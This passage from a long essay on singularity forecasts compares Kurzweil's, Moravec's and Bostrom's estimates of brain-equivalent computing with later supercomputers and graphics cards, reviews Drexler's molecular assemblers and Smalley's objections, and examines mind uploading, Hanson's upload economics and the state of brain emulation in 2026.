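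The third event comes closest to Finney's threshold, at which computers supply most of the world's thinking. For this event, Kurzweil compared all living human brains with the computing that the world buys in one year. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and annual spending would reach $1 trillion. That is a billion times $1,000, so it would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, the same as the total for ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each.

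Kurzweil wrote that this would not yet be the singularity, because it would not expand intelligence profoundly enough. He set the date at 2045, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's new computing to be a billion times more powerful than all human brains combined. But he gave no reason why a billionfold excess should transform human affairs when a thousandfold or millionfold one would not. The date also depends on very fast growth. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 takes 30 doublings, or about one every five months between the early 2030s and 2045. Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

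Kurzweil's 2029 date concerns what a machine can do rather than the power of its hardware. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, a judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought the software would take about a decade longer than the hardware, so he saw brain-equivalent hardware as an early stage on the way to passing the test, and passing the test as an early stage on the way to the singularity in 2045.

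### What a factor of a thousand costs

If computing power doubles every two years, underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand makes the forecast 20 years too early, because ten doublings multiply power by 1,024. The error is 15 years if power doubles every 18 months, and ten if it doubles every year. Kurzweil, who assumed that doubling times would shrink, put it at only about eight years.

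He used this to defend his forecast, and he was partly right. A very inaccurate estimate of the brain's computing power is good enough for judging whether cheap brain-equivalent hardware is likely this century, but not for identifying a specific event. Bostrom's lower and upper figures for the brain differ by a factor of exactly a thousand, so a person who accepts both as possible can't say which of two supercomputers, built more than a decade apart, was the first to match the brain.

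Some specialists thought the uncertainty was much larger. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the hardware short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, hardware would match the brain in about 2012 on the first view and about 2058 on the second.

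The physicist Roger Penrose went further and argued that neurons exploit quantum effects to do things no ordinary computer can. If he is right, no number of doublings in computing power would be enough. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Damien Broderick gives Vinge's answer that if neurons do this by physical means, engineers can learn to do it too, even if the research takes extra decades. Superhuman machines would still be possible, but nobody could predict their arrival from the growth in chip speeds.

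### Very fast insects

In 1989 Thomas Donaldson read Merkle's paper and remarked that he might doubt the estimate by a factor of ten, but that this was trivial. He wanted to know what the number signified, since a computer with the brain's processing rate does nothing of interest without a suitable program. Alexander Chislenko made the same objection in the 1998 discussion. If researchers can model a small insect today and have a million times the memory and speed in 40 years, he wrote, all they will get is "a lot of very fast insects". Anything better would need better design methods, which slow humans or slow artificial evolution would have to produce.

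Vinge's logarithmic formula, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, quantifies this worry. Under the formula, closing the FAQ's gap, from 2 × 10¹² to 10¹⁷ bits per second, would improve the software by less than 40%. According to Moravec, his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, brain-equivalent hardware is not a meaningful threshold.

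Moravec replied that programs had improved whenever researchers got faster machines. At 1 MIPS, a vision program could follow a white line. At 10 MIPS it could track a patch of grey, as a guided missile does, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Software for reading print had also improved along with hardware. AI researchers had been limited to about 1 MIPS for decades, so their failures were weak evidence about what faster machines might do.

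Moravec also noticed that the way people made programs changed with the hardware. Small programs worked best when experts wrote them by hand, but larger ones had so many adjustable numbers that it was better to let them learn from examples. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots, to process large sets of training data and pass on the results to many cheaper machines. Companies now develop and distribute AI models in nearly the same way.

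He had a biological reason to think that a machine could acquire most of its abilities through learning. The human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one. The brain must therefore consist largely of regular structures that experience shapes. Bostrom similarly argued that a few learning rules, a suitable initial structure and a rich flow of sights and sounds might be enough for a machine to learn as a child does.

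Kurzweil accepted that software was a separate problem. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him as calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient". He expected scientists to find the missing software by scanning the brain and working out how its regions function.

These replies make it likely that better software will follow better hardware, but they don't establish how soon. Bostrom also saw that hardware and software can't be separated as neatly as the forecast requires, because the amount of hardware needed depends on what programmers know. The low estimate of 10¹⁴ assumes very efficient programs that each replace a thousand neurons. People might learn to write such programs only by first simulating a brain neuron by neuron, at 10¹⁷. In that case 10¹⁴ would be enough only after somebody had already built a human-equivalent machine that used far more.

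Later events favoured Moravec's view over Chislenko's. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did poorly with larger ones. In 2012 researchers in Toronto used it to train a network of 650,000 artificial neurons on two graphics cards made for video games, and won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin. They had better techniques and far more data than anyone in 1998, but much of the method's apparent weakness had been due to a shortage of computing power. The two cards together performed about 3 × 10¹² operations per second, about 3% of Moravec's estimate for a brain.

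### When real computers passed the estimates

Supercomputers overtook one estimate after another. The years below are those in which a machine first achieved the rate on the standard test for ranking supercomputers, which uses high-precision arithmetic:

| Operations per second | Whose estimate | First machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Moravec, in 1974 | ASCI Red, 1996 |
| 10¹³ | Moravec, in the 1980s | Earth Simulator, 2002 |
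| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, in 1998 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| 10¹⁵ | Open Philanthropy, in 2020 | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, in 2005 | K computer, 2011 |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom's upper bound | Summit, 2018 |
| 10¹⁹ | Kurzweil, for copying a particular mind | None by December 2026 |

The comparison is rough because one step of a processor may not be equivalent to one step of a neuron, or even of a different processor. Even so, Bostrom's forecasts were accurate. Computers reached 10¹⁴ operations per second and, 13 years later, 10¹⁷, both within the ranges he gave.

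Human affairs did not change on any of these occasions. Blue Gene/L ran simulations of nuclear weapons, much as Moravec had predicted for such expensive machines. In 2013 a team used the K computer, which was fast enough to match a brain on Kurzweil's estimate, to simulate a network with about 2% as many neurons as a human brain. One second of the network's activity took 40 minutes to compute. The programs were far less efficient than the estimate required, which was Bostrom's point.

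Cheap machines took longer. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card launched in January 2025 at $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second at ordinary precision. Its price is close to $1,000 in 1998 money, although a complete computer costs more. Moravec's forecast of the 2020s was about right. Kurzweil's was too early, because his threshold was a hundred times higher, at 10¹⁶ operations per second. Nvidia's RTX 5080, launched at $999, is nearly 200 times too slow to meet it at ordinary precision, and more than five times too slow at the very low precision that some AI programs can use.

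Even the FAQ's odd criterion had been met by October 2022, about eight years earlier than the FAQ's own arithmetic implied. The FAQ rated a single chip by multiplying its number of processing units by their speed and the bits they handle. By that measure, a hundred of Nvidia's RTX 4090 cards deliver about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, and that month they cost about $160,000, roughly as much as one engineer. ChatGPT came out the following month, but this was a coincidence, since OpenAI had trained it on data-centre machines that cost far more than an engineer.

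Training useful AI took more computing power than one brain has, and running it can take much less, so matching one brain was not a turning point for either. A computer that matched a brain's power and learned as efficiently would need about 20 years to learn what an adult knows, so researchers who want to try many designs need far more power. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, as many as a brain performs in a century at Moravec's rate. Running a trained model with 70 billion adjustable numbers takes roughly 1.4 × 10¹² operations per second, under 2% of Moravec's rate, to write ten words or parts of words a second.

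Kurzweil's milestone for 2029 has held up better than his hardware dates. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked by text with a person and a program for five minutes and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Stricter versions of the Turing test, including the one he bet on, allow hours of expert questioning. Kurzweil was wrong about the method, though, since the models learned mainly from human writing rather than brain scans.

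Computers have not yet matched all human brains combined. At Moravec's rate for the brain, 8.3 billion brains perform about 8 × 10²³ operations per second. If the world's data centres held the equivalent of 30 million Nvidia H100 chips, a plausible order of magnitude for 2026, they would supply about 3 × 10²², or 4% of that total. Matching the total would take fewer than five doublings of that capacity. At Kurzweil's rate, the data centres would supply only 0.04% of the total, and matching it would take between eleven and twelve doublings.

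The threshold for 2045, 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000, is much further away. Moravec estimated that the machines available to AI researchers in 1998 ran at 500 MIPS. The $999 card of 2025 is about 110,000 times faster, a doubling every 19 months. If that pace continued, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2090.

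## Machines that build with atoms and copy themselves

People need years to build the factory that makes the next computer, however fast the current one is. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler described assemblers, programmable molecular machines that would make such factories unnecessary by building objects atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Krieger and colleagues noted in the Extropian FAQ that some people expected nanotechnology to cause the singularity, and that Drexler reportedly thought this would happen much sooner than 2035. Sandberg's definition of the singularity, reprinted by Nanotechnology Now from the Extropians' lexicon, lists nanotechnology first among the things that would power it, ahead of neuroscience and AI.

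### One copier and its descendants

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's description at length. He imagined a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box moves the arm according to instructions on a tape, while conveyors bring in molecules. The arm pushes each molecule into place on an unfinished object, where it bonds on contact. Because the arm would be fifty million times shorter than a human arm, Drexler expected it to be able to swing back and forth fifty million times as quickly, so it could easily make a million movements a second.

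To copy itself, the machine would also need extra arms, equipment for processing chemicals and a simple computer. Drexler put the total at less than 150 million atoms, then raised the figure to a billion to be safe. A machine that placed a million atoms a second would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide.

If every copy also makes copies, the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines, whereas the original working alone would have made only 36 copies. If the machines consist of carbon, all 69 billion together would weigh little more than a milligram, and about eight hours later the total would reach a ton.

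The doubling continues only while every machine has materials and energy, and a bottle of chemicals soon runs out. Still, the example shows why people expected an abrupt change. Developing the first self-copying machine might cost billions of dollars, but its descendants would cost little more than what they consume. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares this with the potato, which has intricate molecular machinery but sells for less than a dollar a pound because potatoes make more potatoes.

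### Precision, versatility and copying

Drexler's machine combines three abilities that people often treated as one. It places atoms exactly, it builds many different things to order, and it copies itself. Each can exist without the others:

| | Places atoms exactly | Builds many things to order | Copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's initials in xenon atoms, 1989 | Yes | No | No |
| A bacterium | Yes, within its molecules | No | Yes |
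| RepRap 3D printer, 2008 | No | Yes, in plastic | Partly |
| Drexler's replicator, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Atomic precision alone was no use as a threshold, because IBM's researchers had achieved it on a small scale before most of the Extropians had heard of the singularity. Versatility is hard to define, since nobody has said how many products a general-purpose assembler must be able to make. Drexler never claimed an assembler could make everything. As Freitas and Merkle point out, *Engines of Creation* uses the phrase "universal assembler" only in a section heading, and Drexler wrote that assemblers would be unable to build some things that could exist.

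The ability to self-copy also comes in degrees. Krieger and colleagues thought that even machines 99% capable of copying themselves would have dramatic economic effects, but they did not explain what the 99% measured. Suppose it is the machines' share of the labour, f, and a team can build one machine a month by hand. Once the existing machines do 99% of the work on each new one, the same team can finish 100 a month. At 99.9%, it can finish 1,000. In general, the team's output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), then stays at that level unless the team grows. The need for people stops limiting growth only when f = 1.

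So the economic upheaval could be well under way before any machine fully copied itself. The parts a machine can't make for itself may also be the hardest to make. In 2008 the RepRap, a 3D printer designed at the University of Bath, printed the plastic parts for a second printer, but people still had to buy the motors and electronics and assemble it. A machine that makes 99% of its own parts by weight but cannot make its own computer chip still depends on a chip factory.

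### The dates

According to the retrospective essay *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler predicted in 1986 that assemblers would arrive in 30 years, by about 2016. In a 1993 forecast for *Wired* magazine, preserved by Elon University, he wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to devices of molecular size around 2015, which would put the power of a million supercomputers in a pocket. This second forecast was about computer parts rather than assemblers. It was much too optimistic because a 2015 phone had the power of only a few 1993 supercomputers.

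The FAQ's answer about nanotechnology probably dates from 1993 or 1994. Its author thought the technology could arrive in as little as ten years but personally guessed 20 or 25, or between 2013 and 2019. Ten years later, Freitas and Merkle considered an assembler plausible in one to two decades, or by 2024 at the latest, and reported that most estimates ran from one to four decades. In 2005, according to Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, Kurzweil forecast full molecular nanotechnology by around 2025.

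These forecasts had much less evidence behind them than the ones for computer hardware, because nobody had built even a crude assembler, so there was no trend of yearly improvement to extrapolate. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson complained that Drexler privately expressed dramatic opinions about how soon nanotechnology would come and how fast the world would then change, but had not, to Hanson's knowledge, defended them in public.

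Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, declined to give a date when Pescovitz interviewed him at a nanotechnology conference in November 1997 for *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Smalley said there was no sensible way of telling, and he expected success to look very far away until one morning it was in the newspaper. If he was right, the event would be almost impossible to forecast, though easy to date afterwards.

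The FAQ also gives a good explanation for the delay, which it credits to Tim May, another member of the circle. May thought the main obstacle was finding profitable uses for the intermediate steps, so that each could pay for the next. Chipmakers could sell every generation of chips, but a company with a tenth of an assembler had nothing to sell. Governments might have paid instead. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* is by a writer who once believed that a credible fear of Al Qaeda working on nanotechnology in 2001 would have been enough to bring this about, but who later changed his mind.

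### A prize for a robot arm

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, tried to turn the goal into something a panel of judges could check. Its Feynman Grand Prize offers $250,000 to the first team to build two devices. Freitas and Merkle date the prize to November 1995 and the Foresight Institute itself to 1996. They set out the terms in units of a nanometre, a billionth of a metre:

- A robot arm must fit inside a cube 100 nanometres wide. It must reach any position within a 50-nanometre cube to an accuracy of 0.1 nanometres, which is less than the width of an atom, and make at least 1,000 accurate movements a second for a full minute.
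- A computing device must fit inside a 50-nanometre cube and add any two 8-bit numbers. It must give the answer as a pattern of tiny raised bumps on a flat surface.
- The team must hand over at least 32 copies of each, some of which the judges may test to destruction.

The prize sets an exact criterion, and a winning entry would have a date. But neither device has to copy itself, and self-copying was the ability that was supposed to transform the economy. Speed matters less than this ability. An arm that placed one atom with each movement, at the minimum speed in the rules, would take about 12 days to build a billion-atom copy of itself, but its descendants could still weigh a ton in total after about two years.

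In a newsgroup discussion, Hal Finney (1996, *Feynman Grand Prize comments*) argued that anyone able to build such an arm could already build almost anything of that size, but might still lack the means to produce large quantities. A scale model of the Eiffel Tower, he said, would have tested the ability equally well. He thought the rules assumed that researchers would first use the fine tip of a microscope to push atoms into place and only later learn to make many copies. If nanotechnology instead grew out of biology, with protein machines gradually adapted to handle tougher materials, quantity would come first and precision with strong materials last, so the prize would be no more than "an extra 'congratulations'" at the end.

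Finney also disliked the requirement for bumps, which would disqualify a purely electronic adder. Another contributor defended it because an assembler needs computers that can drive moving parts, and argued that a cheap electronic adder might even reduce the incentive to develop assemblers. The same person doubted that the $250,000 prize would motivate anybody, since a team with the resources to win would hardly need the money.

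### Nanotechnology with and without superintelligence

In his comment for the 1998 discussion, Bostrom named superintelligence and nanotechnology as the two most important technologies. He used "nanotechnology" to mean mature molecular manufacturing with a nearly general assembler. He left open which would come first.

Bostrom expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring very fast progress by the standards of 1998, but he did not think it would bring a singularity. An assembler builds whatever its instructions specify, and somebody has to work those out. Designing complex machines and medical instruments would be an enormous job for human engineers, and he thought it would presumably take several years before nanotechnology made most things.

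Vinge agreed with the conclusion but gave a gloomier reason. He thought that without superhuman minds, people's tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. He compared the result to the "golden age" described by Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist who had argued in 1969 that progress was coming to an end.

Bostrom thought there might still be a singularity with superintelligence but no nanotechnology. Important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, even though nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days. He thought this especially likely if one counts thinking and experience among the important features, since these could change without anyone rebuilding cities. Max More, however, expected physical changes to take time unless full nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence.

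Bostrom expected that whichever came first, superintelligence or nanotechnology, would soon lead to the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology should make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain, and he guessed that methods such as neural networks would then produce superintelligence, perhaps within a few years. If the software proved very hard, people might use nanotechnology to upload human minds and run them faster. If uploading failed too, the singularity would be delayed.

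The case against nanotechnology as a singularity in its own right therefore depends on design being the bottleneck. The best reply is that much wealth can be produced without new designs. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's Spring* reports that J. Storrs Hall and Robert Freitas independently estimated that mature nanotechnology could replicate every building, road, vehicle and factory in the United States in a week. These are worth $80 trillion, so the rate of production would be more than a hundred times that of the whole US economy. Engineers would have to adapt existing designs to the new methods, but they wouldn't have to invent new kinds of buildings or bridges. A change on that scale would break with every past pattern of economic growth, even if no mind became more intelligent. Bostrom and Vinge could exclude it only because they reserved the word "singularity" for something else.

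Sandberg doubted that it would happen so abruptly. In his comment he wrote that being able to make powerful devices does not mean knowing how to use them well, and that the first owner would be unlikely to gain unlimited power. Competing groups and early prototypes would exist by then, as they did with nuclear weapons, which never gave the United States control of the world.

John Clark, a list member, took the opposite view from Bostrom and Vinge. Hanson quotes him in the posts by Finney and colleagues as arguing that AI was only one path towards the singularity. Nanotechnology was another, quantum computers might be a third, and "you only need one path to go somewhere." Hanson replied that he would first have to hear why any of these should astronomically increase the rate at which people make discoveries.

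Clark and Bostrom disagreed less than it seems. If assemblers lead to powerful computers and those lead to superintelligence, nanotechnology is a path to superintelligence, and the first assembler could be the trigger. But the first assembler and the arrival of superintelligence are separate events, which on Bostrom's account might be a few years apart if the software is easy to develop and much further apart if it is hard.

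### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley doubted that anyone could build the machine. He told Pescovitz that a robot picking up single atoms would have fingers that were too fat, since they too must be made of atoms, and too sticky to let go. A chemical reaction also involves ten or twenty nearby atoms, each able to move in three directions, so the robot might have to control 60 kinds of movement at once. In 1997 he still thought it could work with a catalyst or an enzyme at the tip of the finger.

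By 2003 Smalley was much more hostile. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters in which Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a machine nobody had proposed. Drexler's arm would hold a reactive molecule and press it against the right spot. The atoms inside the molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours, so the arm would not need a separate finger for each one. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He said enzymes produce the right one, but the known enzymes work in water, and living things that depend on them cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably without enzymes.

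Drexler had a good answer about the fingers but no comparable answer about the list, because only experiments could show how long it was. He pointed to calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which supported the physics but could not replace a working example. Living cells do prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, as supporters of nanotechnology often said. But cells use a narrow range of materials, so they do not prove that a machine can be as versatile as Drexler wanted, which was the ability Smalley had most reason to doubt.

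Drexler's proposal had also changed since 1986. In the letters he described desktop factories with conveyors and positioning devices, rather than swarms of roaming replicators. Such a factory could still build more factories, so the doubling argument still applies, but to a larger machine. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* worked out a version made of many tiny fabricators, and argued that it should be able to duplicate itself and might follow quite soon after the first fabricator. The change makes the threshold harder to date, because the first molecular fabricator and the first factory that copies itself would be separate events. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* quotes Drexler as later calling the idea of building "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation.

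### Building with atoms in 2026

Of the three abilities, precision has advanced furthest. In 2012 a team led by Michelle Simmons in Sydney made a working transistor from a single phosphorus atom, which they had placed in silicon with a scanning tunnelling microscope. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) reports a preprint from the end of May on placing carbon atoms with extreme precision, but still considers Drexler's vision far from reality. John Clark (2026), in *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, welcomed what appears to be the same paper. He wrote that scanning tunnelling microscopes had long let researchers control where atoms went but not how they bonded, and he took the result as proof that the sceptics were wrong about sticky fingers. The result is evidence against a flat claim of impossibility, but it adds only one reaction to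 the list and so does not settle Smalley's doubt about the list's length.

Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or a molecular factory that copies itself, and the Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* still lists the Grand Prize as unclaimed. In 2018 a team in Munich built a 25-nanometre robot arm from DNA and steered it with electric fields. The arm was small enough for the prize but much too floppy to position anything to within 0.1 nanometres.

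The DNA arm belongs to the biological route that Finney preferred, which has produced most of the progress. David Baker, who won one of Foresight's smaller annual prizes in 2004, received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for designing new proteins. The online notebook *Nanotechnology* (1995), whose author once expected Drexler's machines to transform the world, concluded in July 2026 that molecular technology keeps improving but has become wet, random and chemical instead of rigid and mechanical. This progress produces many useful molecules but no obvious first assembler whose arrival could be dated.

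Clark wondered for years whether AI or nanotechnology would come first, and he thinks AI did, in about 2022. Bostrom had suggested that nanotechnology might supply the computers AI needed, but ordinary chip factories supplied them. He also predicted that a superintelligence would quickly develop nanotechnology, which is still an open question.

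## Copying a human mind into a computer

Someone with an assembler and a computer as fast as a brain would still need a program that thinks. Uploading offered a possible way around this, because copying a brain would let engineers create a human-level mind without designing one.

### Scanning a dead brain or replacing a living one

One method is to preserve a brain after death, cut it into very thin slices, photograph them through microscopes and trace which neurons connect to which. A computer then runs a model of every neuron, connected in the same pattern. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), Merkle proposed cutting the brain into about 70,000 slices, each a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and imaging them at a resolution of 10 nanometres, enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. He estimated that this would take a thousand electron microscopes three years, and expected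 the whole project to cost less than a billion dollars within one or two decades. The raw images would fill about 10²² bits, so computers would reduce them to a "stick figure" of each neuron, with about 100 bits to describe each synapse.

The other method replaces a living brain bit by bit. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, imagined a patient lying awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The surgeon measures the activity of the top layer and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient can press a button to let the program briefly take over from the tissue. If this makes no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer. In the end the skull is empty and the mind runs on the computer. Moravec thought the patient would stay conscious throughout. In Krieger and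 colleagues' version, tiny computers built with nanotechnology replace the neurons inside the head.

The two methods need different things:

| | Scan and simulate | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Every connection in a preserved brain, once | The structure and activity of each layer in a living brain |
| Models of neurons | Must be good enough before anyone switches on the whole | The surgeon can adjust them to match the tissue they replace |
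| Computing power | A slow computer will do at first | Must keep up with the rest of the brain |

Copying a mind requires more than a wiring diagram, which shows that two neurons connect but not how strongly, or how each responds to a signal. Merkle hoped that chemical stains would help, since some bind only to the molecules that control a neuron's electrical behaviour. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson argued that a good enough model of each small part of the brain must exist, because ordinary physics and chemistry act locally and brains survive small disturbances, though he admitted it might be hard to find.

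### A mind that nobody has to design

Hanson compared uploading a mind to moving a program from one kind of computer to another. A programmer who knows the language can do this without understanding how the program works. Similarly, someone who understood single neurons could copy a mind while knowing almost nothing about how the whole brain produces thought. Moravec wrote in *Ripples and Puddles* that good neuron models and a wiring diagram would reduce AI to daunting problems of instruments and computing power.

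In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Vinge wrote that uploading has a "special virtue" because it avoids most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. Someone who doubts that programmers will ever understand intelligence can still expect a faithful copy of a brain to work. Penrose's claim about quantum effects in neurons would still be an obstacle, but Hanson thought it extremely unlikely to be right.

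Uploading was a candidate for the singularity because, once the first upload succeeded, the uploaded mind could be copied. A child takes about twenty years to become a lawyer, but a copy of an uploaded lawyer could start work at once.

Hanson worked out what this would do to wages. He imagined an upload who practises contract law and doesn't much care whether copies of her exist. She will agree to be copied if the copy's life would be worth living. The copy starts with no money, so it borrows the price of a computer and a body and repays the loan from its earnings.

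Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, the loan and running costs come to $40,000 a year, and the upload would accept a life that costs $10,000. A copy earns $50,000 more than it needs, so another copy is worth making. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, until copying stops at $50,000. If the price of computers then halves, cutting the loan and running costs to $20,000, copying resumes until the wage falls to $30,000.

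Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves like this, but Hanson pointed out that a few willing ones would be enough. A large share of all contract lawyers could then be copies of one person, and human lawyers would have to accept the same wage or leave. He still expected total wealth to rise, so people who owned shares could get richer without working. Uploads who valued life even when it was hard would multiply fastest, and their values would spread.

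Early uploads would lack good bodies and would have to learn most jobs from human colleagues, at human speed. Governments might also ban copying. Above all, the argument depends on human labour still being valuable, because nobody would lend money to copy the lawyer if AI could already do her job. This is why the title begins with "If".

### The first, the first cheap one and the first fast one

The first upload might be a single mind running at normal speed or slower on a very expensive machine. It would be a scientific sensation, but by itself it would hardly be a singularity, because the world would have gained only one more person, no more intelligent than the original.

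Hanson's threshold was the first upload that costs less than a human worker. The "crack of a future dawn" in his subtitle is the day when investors start paying for uploads because they expect a profit. The number of uploads could then grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies for them, far faster than any human population has grown. This threshold fits the broad idea of a break with past patterns better than the first upload does, but it does not meet Vinge's definition, because nobody has become more intelligent than a human. Hanson also thought it unusually easy to foresee, more so than the developments leading up to it.

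However, the day might be hard to identify, because an upload could undercut programmers years before it undercut cleaners, whose jobs Hanson expected to be safe for longer. He also thought that if politics delayed uploading, the transition would probably be more sudden, because computers would get cheaper in the meantime.

The first upload faster than a person would be superhuman only in Vinge's weak sense. Vinge remarked that such uploads would look superhuman from outside without being much greater within. Moravec imagined patients turning up a speed control until they thought a thousand times faster, so that a year's work would take less than nine hours. Hanson calculated that an upload in a body 7 millimetres tall could move and think about 260 times faster than a person, though it would give off enough heat to glow.

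In the 1998 discussion, Max More argued that speed might matter less than it seems, because a very fast scientist still has to wait for experiments to finish and for slower people to cooperate. He thought a few such minds would make little difference, while millions working together would bring very rapid improvements but no sudden break. If he was right, the first fast upload is not much of a threshold unless uploads are also cheap enough to make in large numbers.

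Bostrom's fallback was to upload outstanding people and speed them up if AI software proved too hard to write. Hanson told the mailing list that Vinge explicitly disavowed this analysis, but Vinge replied that he did not think he had written it off. On Bostrom's account, uploading could set off the singularity only if AI had not already done so.

Uploads might also be a step towards strong superhumanity, since engineers can edit a program. Moravec expected fast uploads to get bored, and so to change themselves to delay boredom. They would then enlarge their memories and take in other people's. Hanson thought the upload era would end when people learned to alter minds this deeply, or when AI caught up, and he found it particularly hard to see beyond that point. In his scenario, wages collapse at the start of the upload era, and something like Vinge's singularity comes at the end.

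### Whether the copy is the same person

Even people who agreed to wait for the first upload might disagree about when it had happened. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec described two views of what a person is. Under body identity, a person is a particular body, so a scan that destroys the brain kills the patient, and the mind in the computer is a deluded impostor. Moravec defended pattern identity, under which a person is the pattern and process that the body carries out, and survives wherever the process continues. He compared a person to a sentence, which is still one sentence however many books print it. He accepted that two copies become different people after living apart for long enough, but he could not say exactly when.

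Suppose researchers scan a dead volunteer in 2050 and produce a program that talks and remembers as she did, and in 2080 surgeons complete the first gradual replacement. A believer in pattern identity would date the first upload to 2050. A strict believer in body identity would say that neither person survived and that nobody had yet been uploaded. Krieger and colleagues would probably choose 2080, because they reserved "uploading" for a gradual process with no break in consciousness and no duplicate. All of them could agree about what the researchers and surgeons did and still disagree about whether it counted as uploading. Asking the volunteer's copy would not settle the question, because it would remember being her on any of these views.

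The best reply is to ignore identity and judge an upload by its behaviour. This works for Hanson's economic threshold, because an employer who hires a lawyer only needs the work done. But behaviour alone is too loose a test for identifying the first upload. One of Moravec's methods was a wearable computer that monitors its owner for years, learns to predict every response, and takes over in a mechanical body when the owner dies. It could convince friends on the telephone that it was the owner, even if nobody had scanned the owner's brain.

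*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. An emulation produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes, while a simulation only has to match the outputs. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will probably invent one.

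This is a better criterion, but it leaves open how much of the brain's inner workings an emulation must reproduce. The field has no standard test, and researchers do not know which biological details matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that most existing models keep the strength of every connection fixed. An emulation built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories. People would disagree about whether it was the first upload or a failed attempt.

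### Brain emulation in 2026

Nobody has emulated a whole brain faithfully, not even a worm's. Wiring diagrams and models have advanced at different rates:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete since 1986 | Reproduces some movements but cannot learn |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete since 2024 | Reproduces responses in feeding and grooming |
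| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Simulates the whole cortex at rest |
| Human | 86 billion | No more than a fragment | Has the right number of neurons, with guessed connections |

The fly model is probably the closest to what the Extropians had in mind. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how a group at Berkeley sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread through the measured wiring. The patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

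Models of larger brains are less like uploads because their wiring is mostly guesswork. The Allen Institute and its partners took seven years to map one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with half a billion synapses, and released the result in April 2025. Later that year, as Dueweke reported for the institute, scientists simulated the entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, although nobody had mapped most of its connections. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of activity. According to Schons, the team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show single cells.

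Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm diagram and roughly $100 per neuron for recent work on young zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $86 billion.

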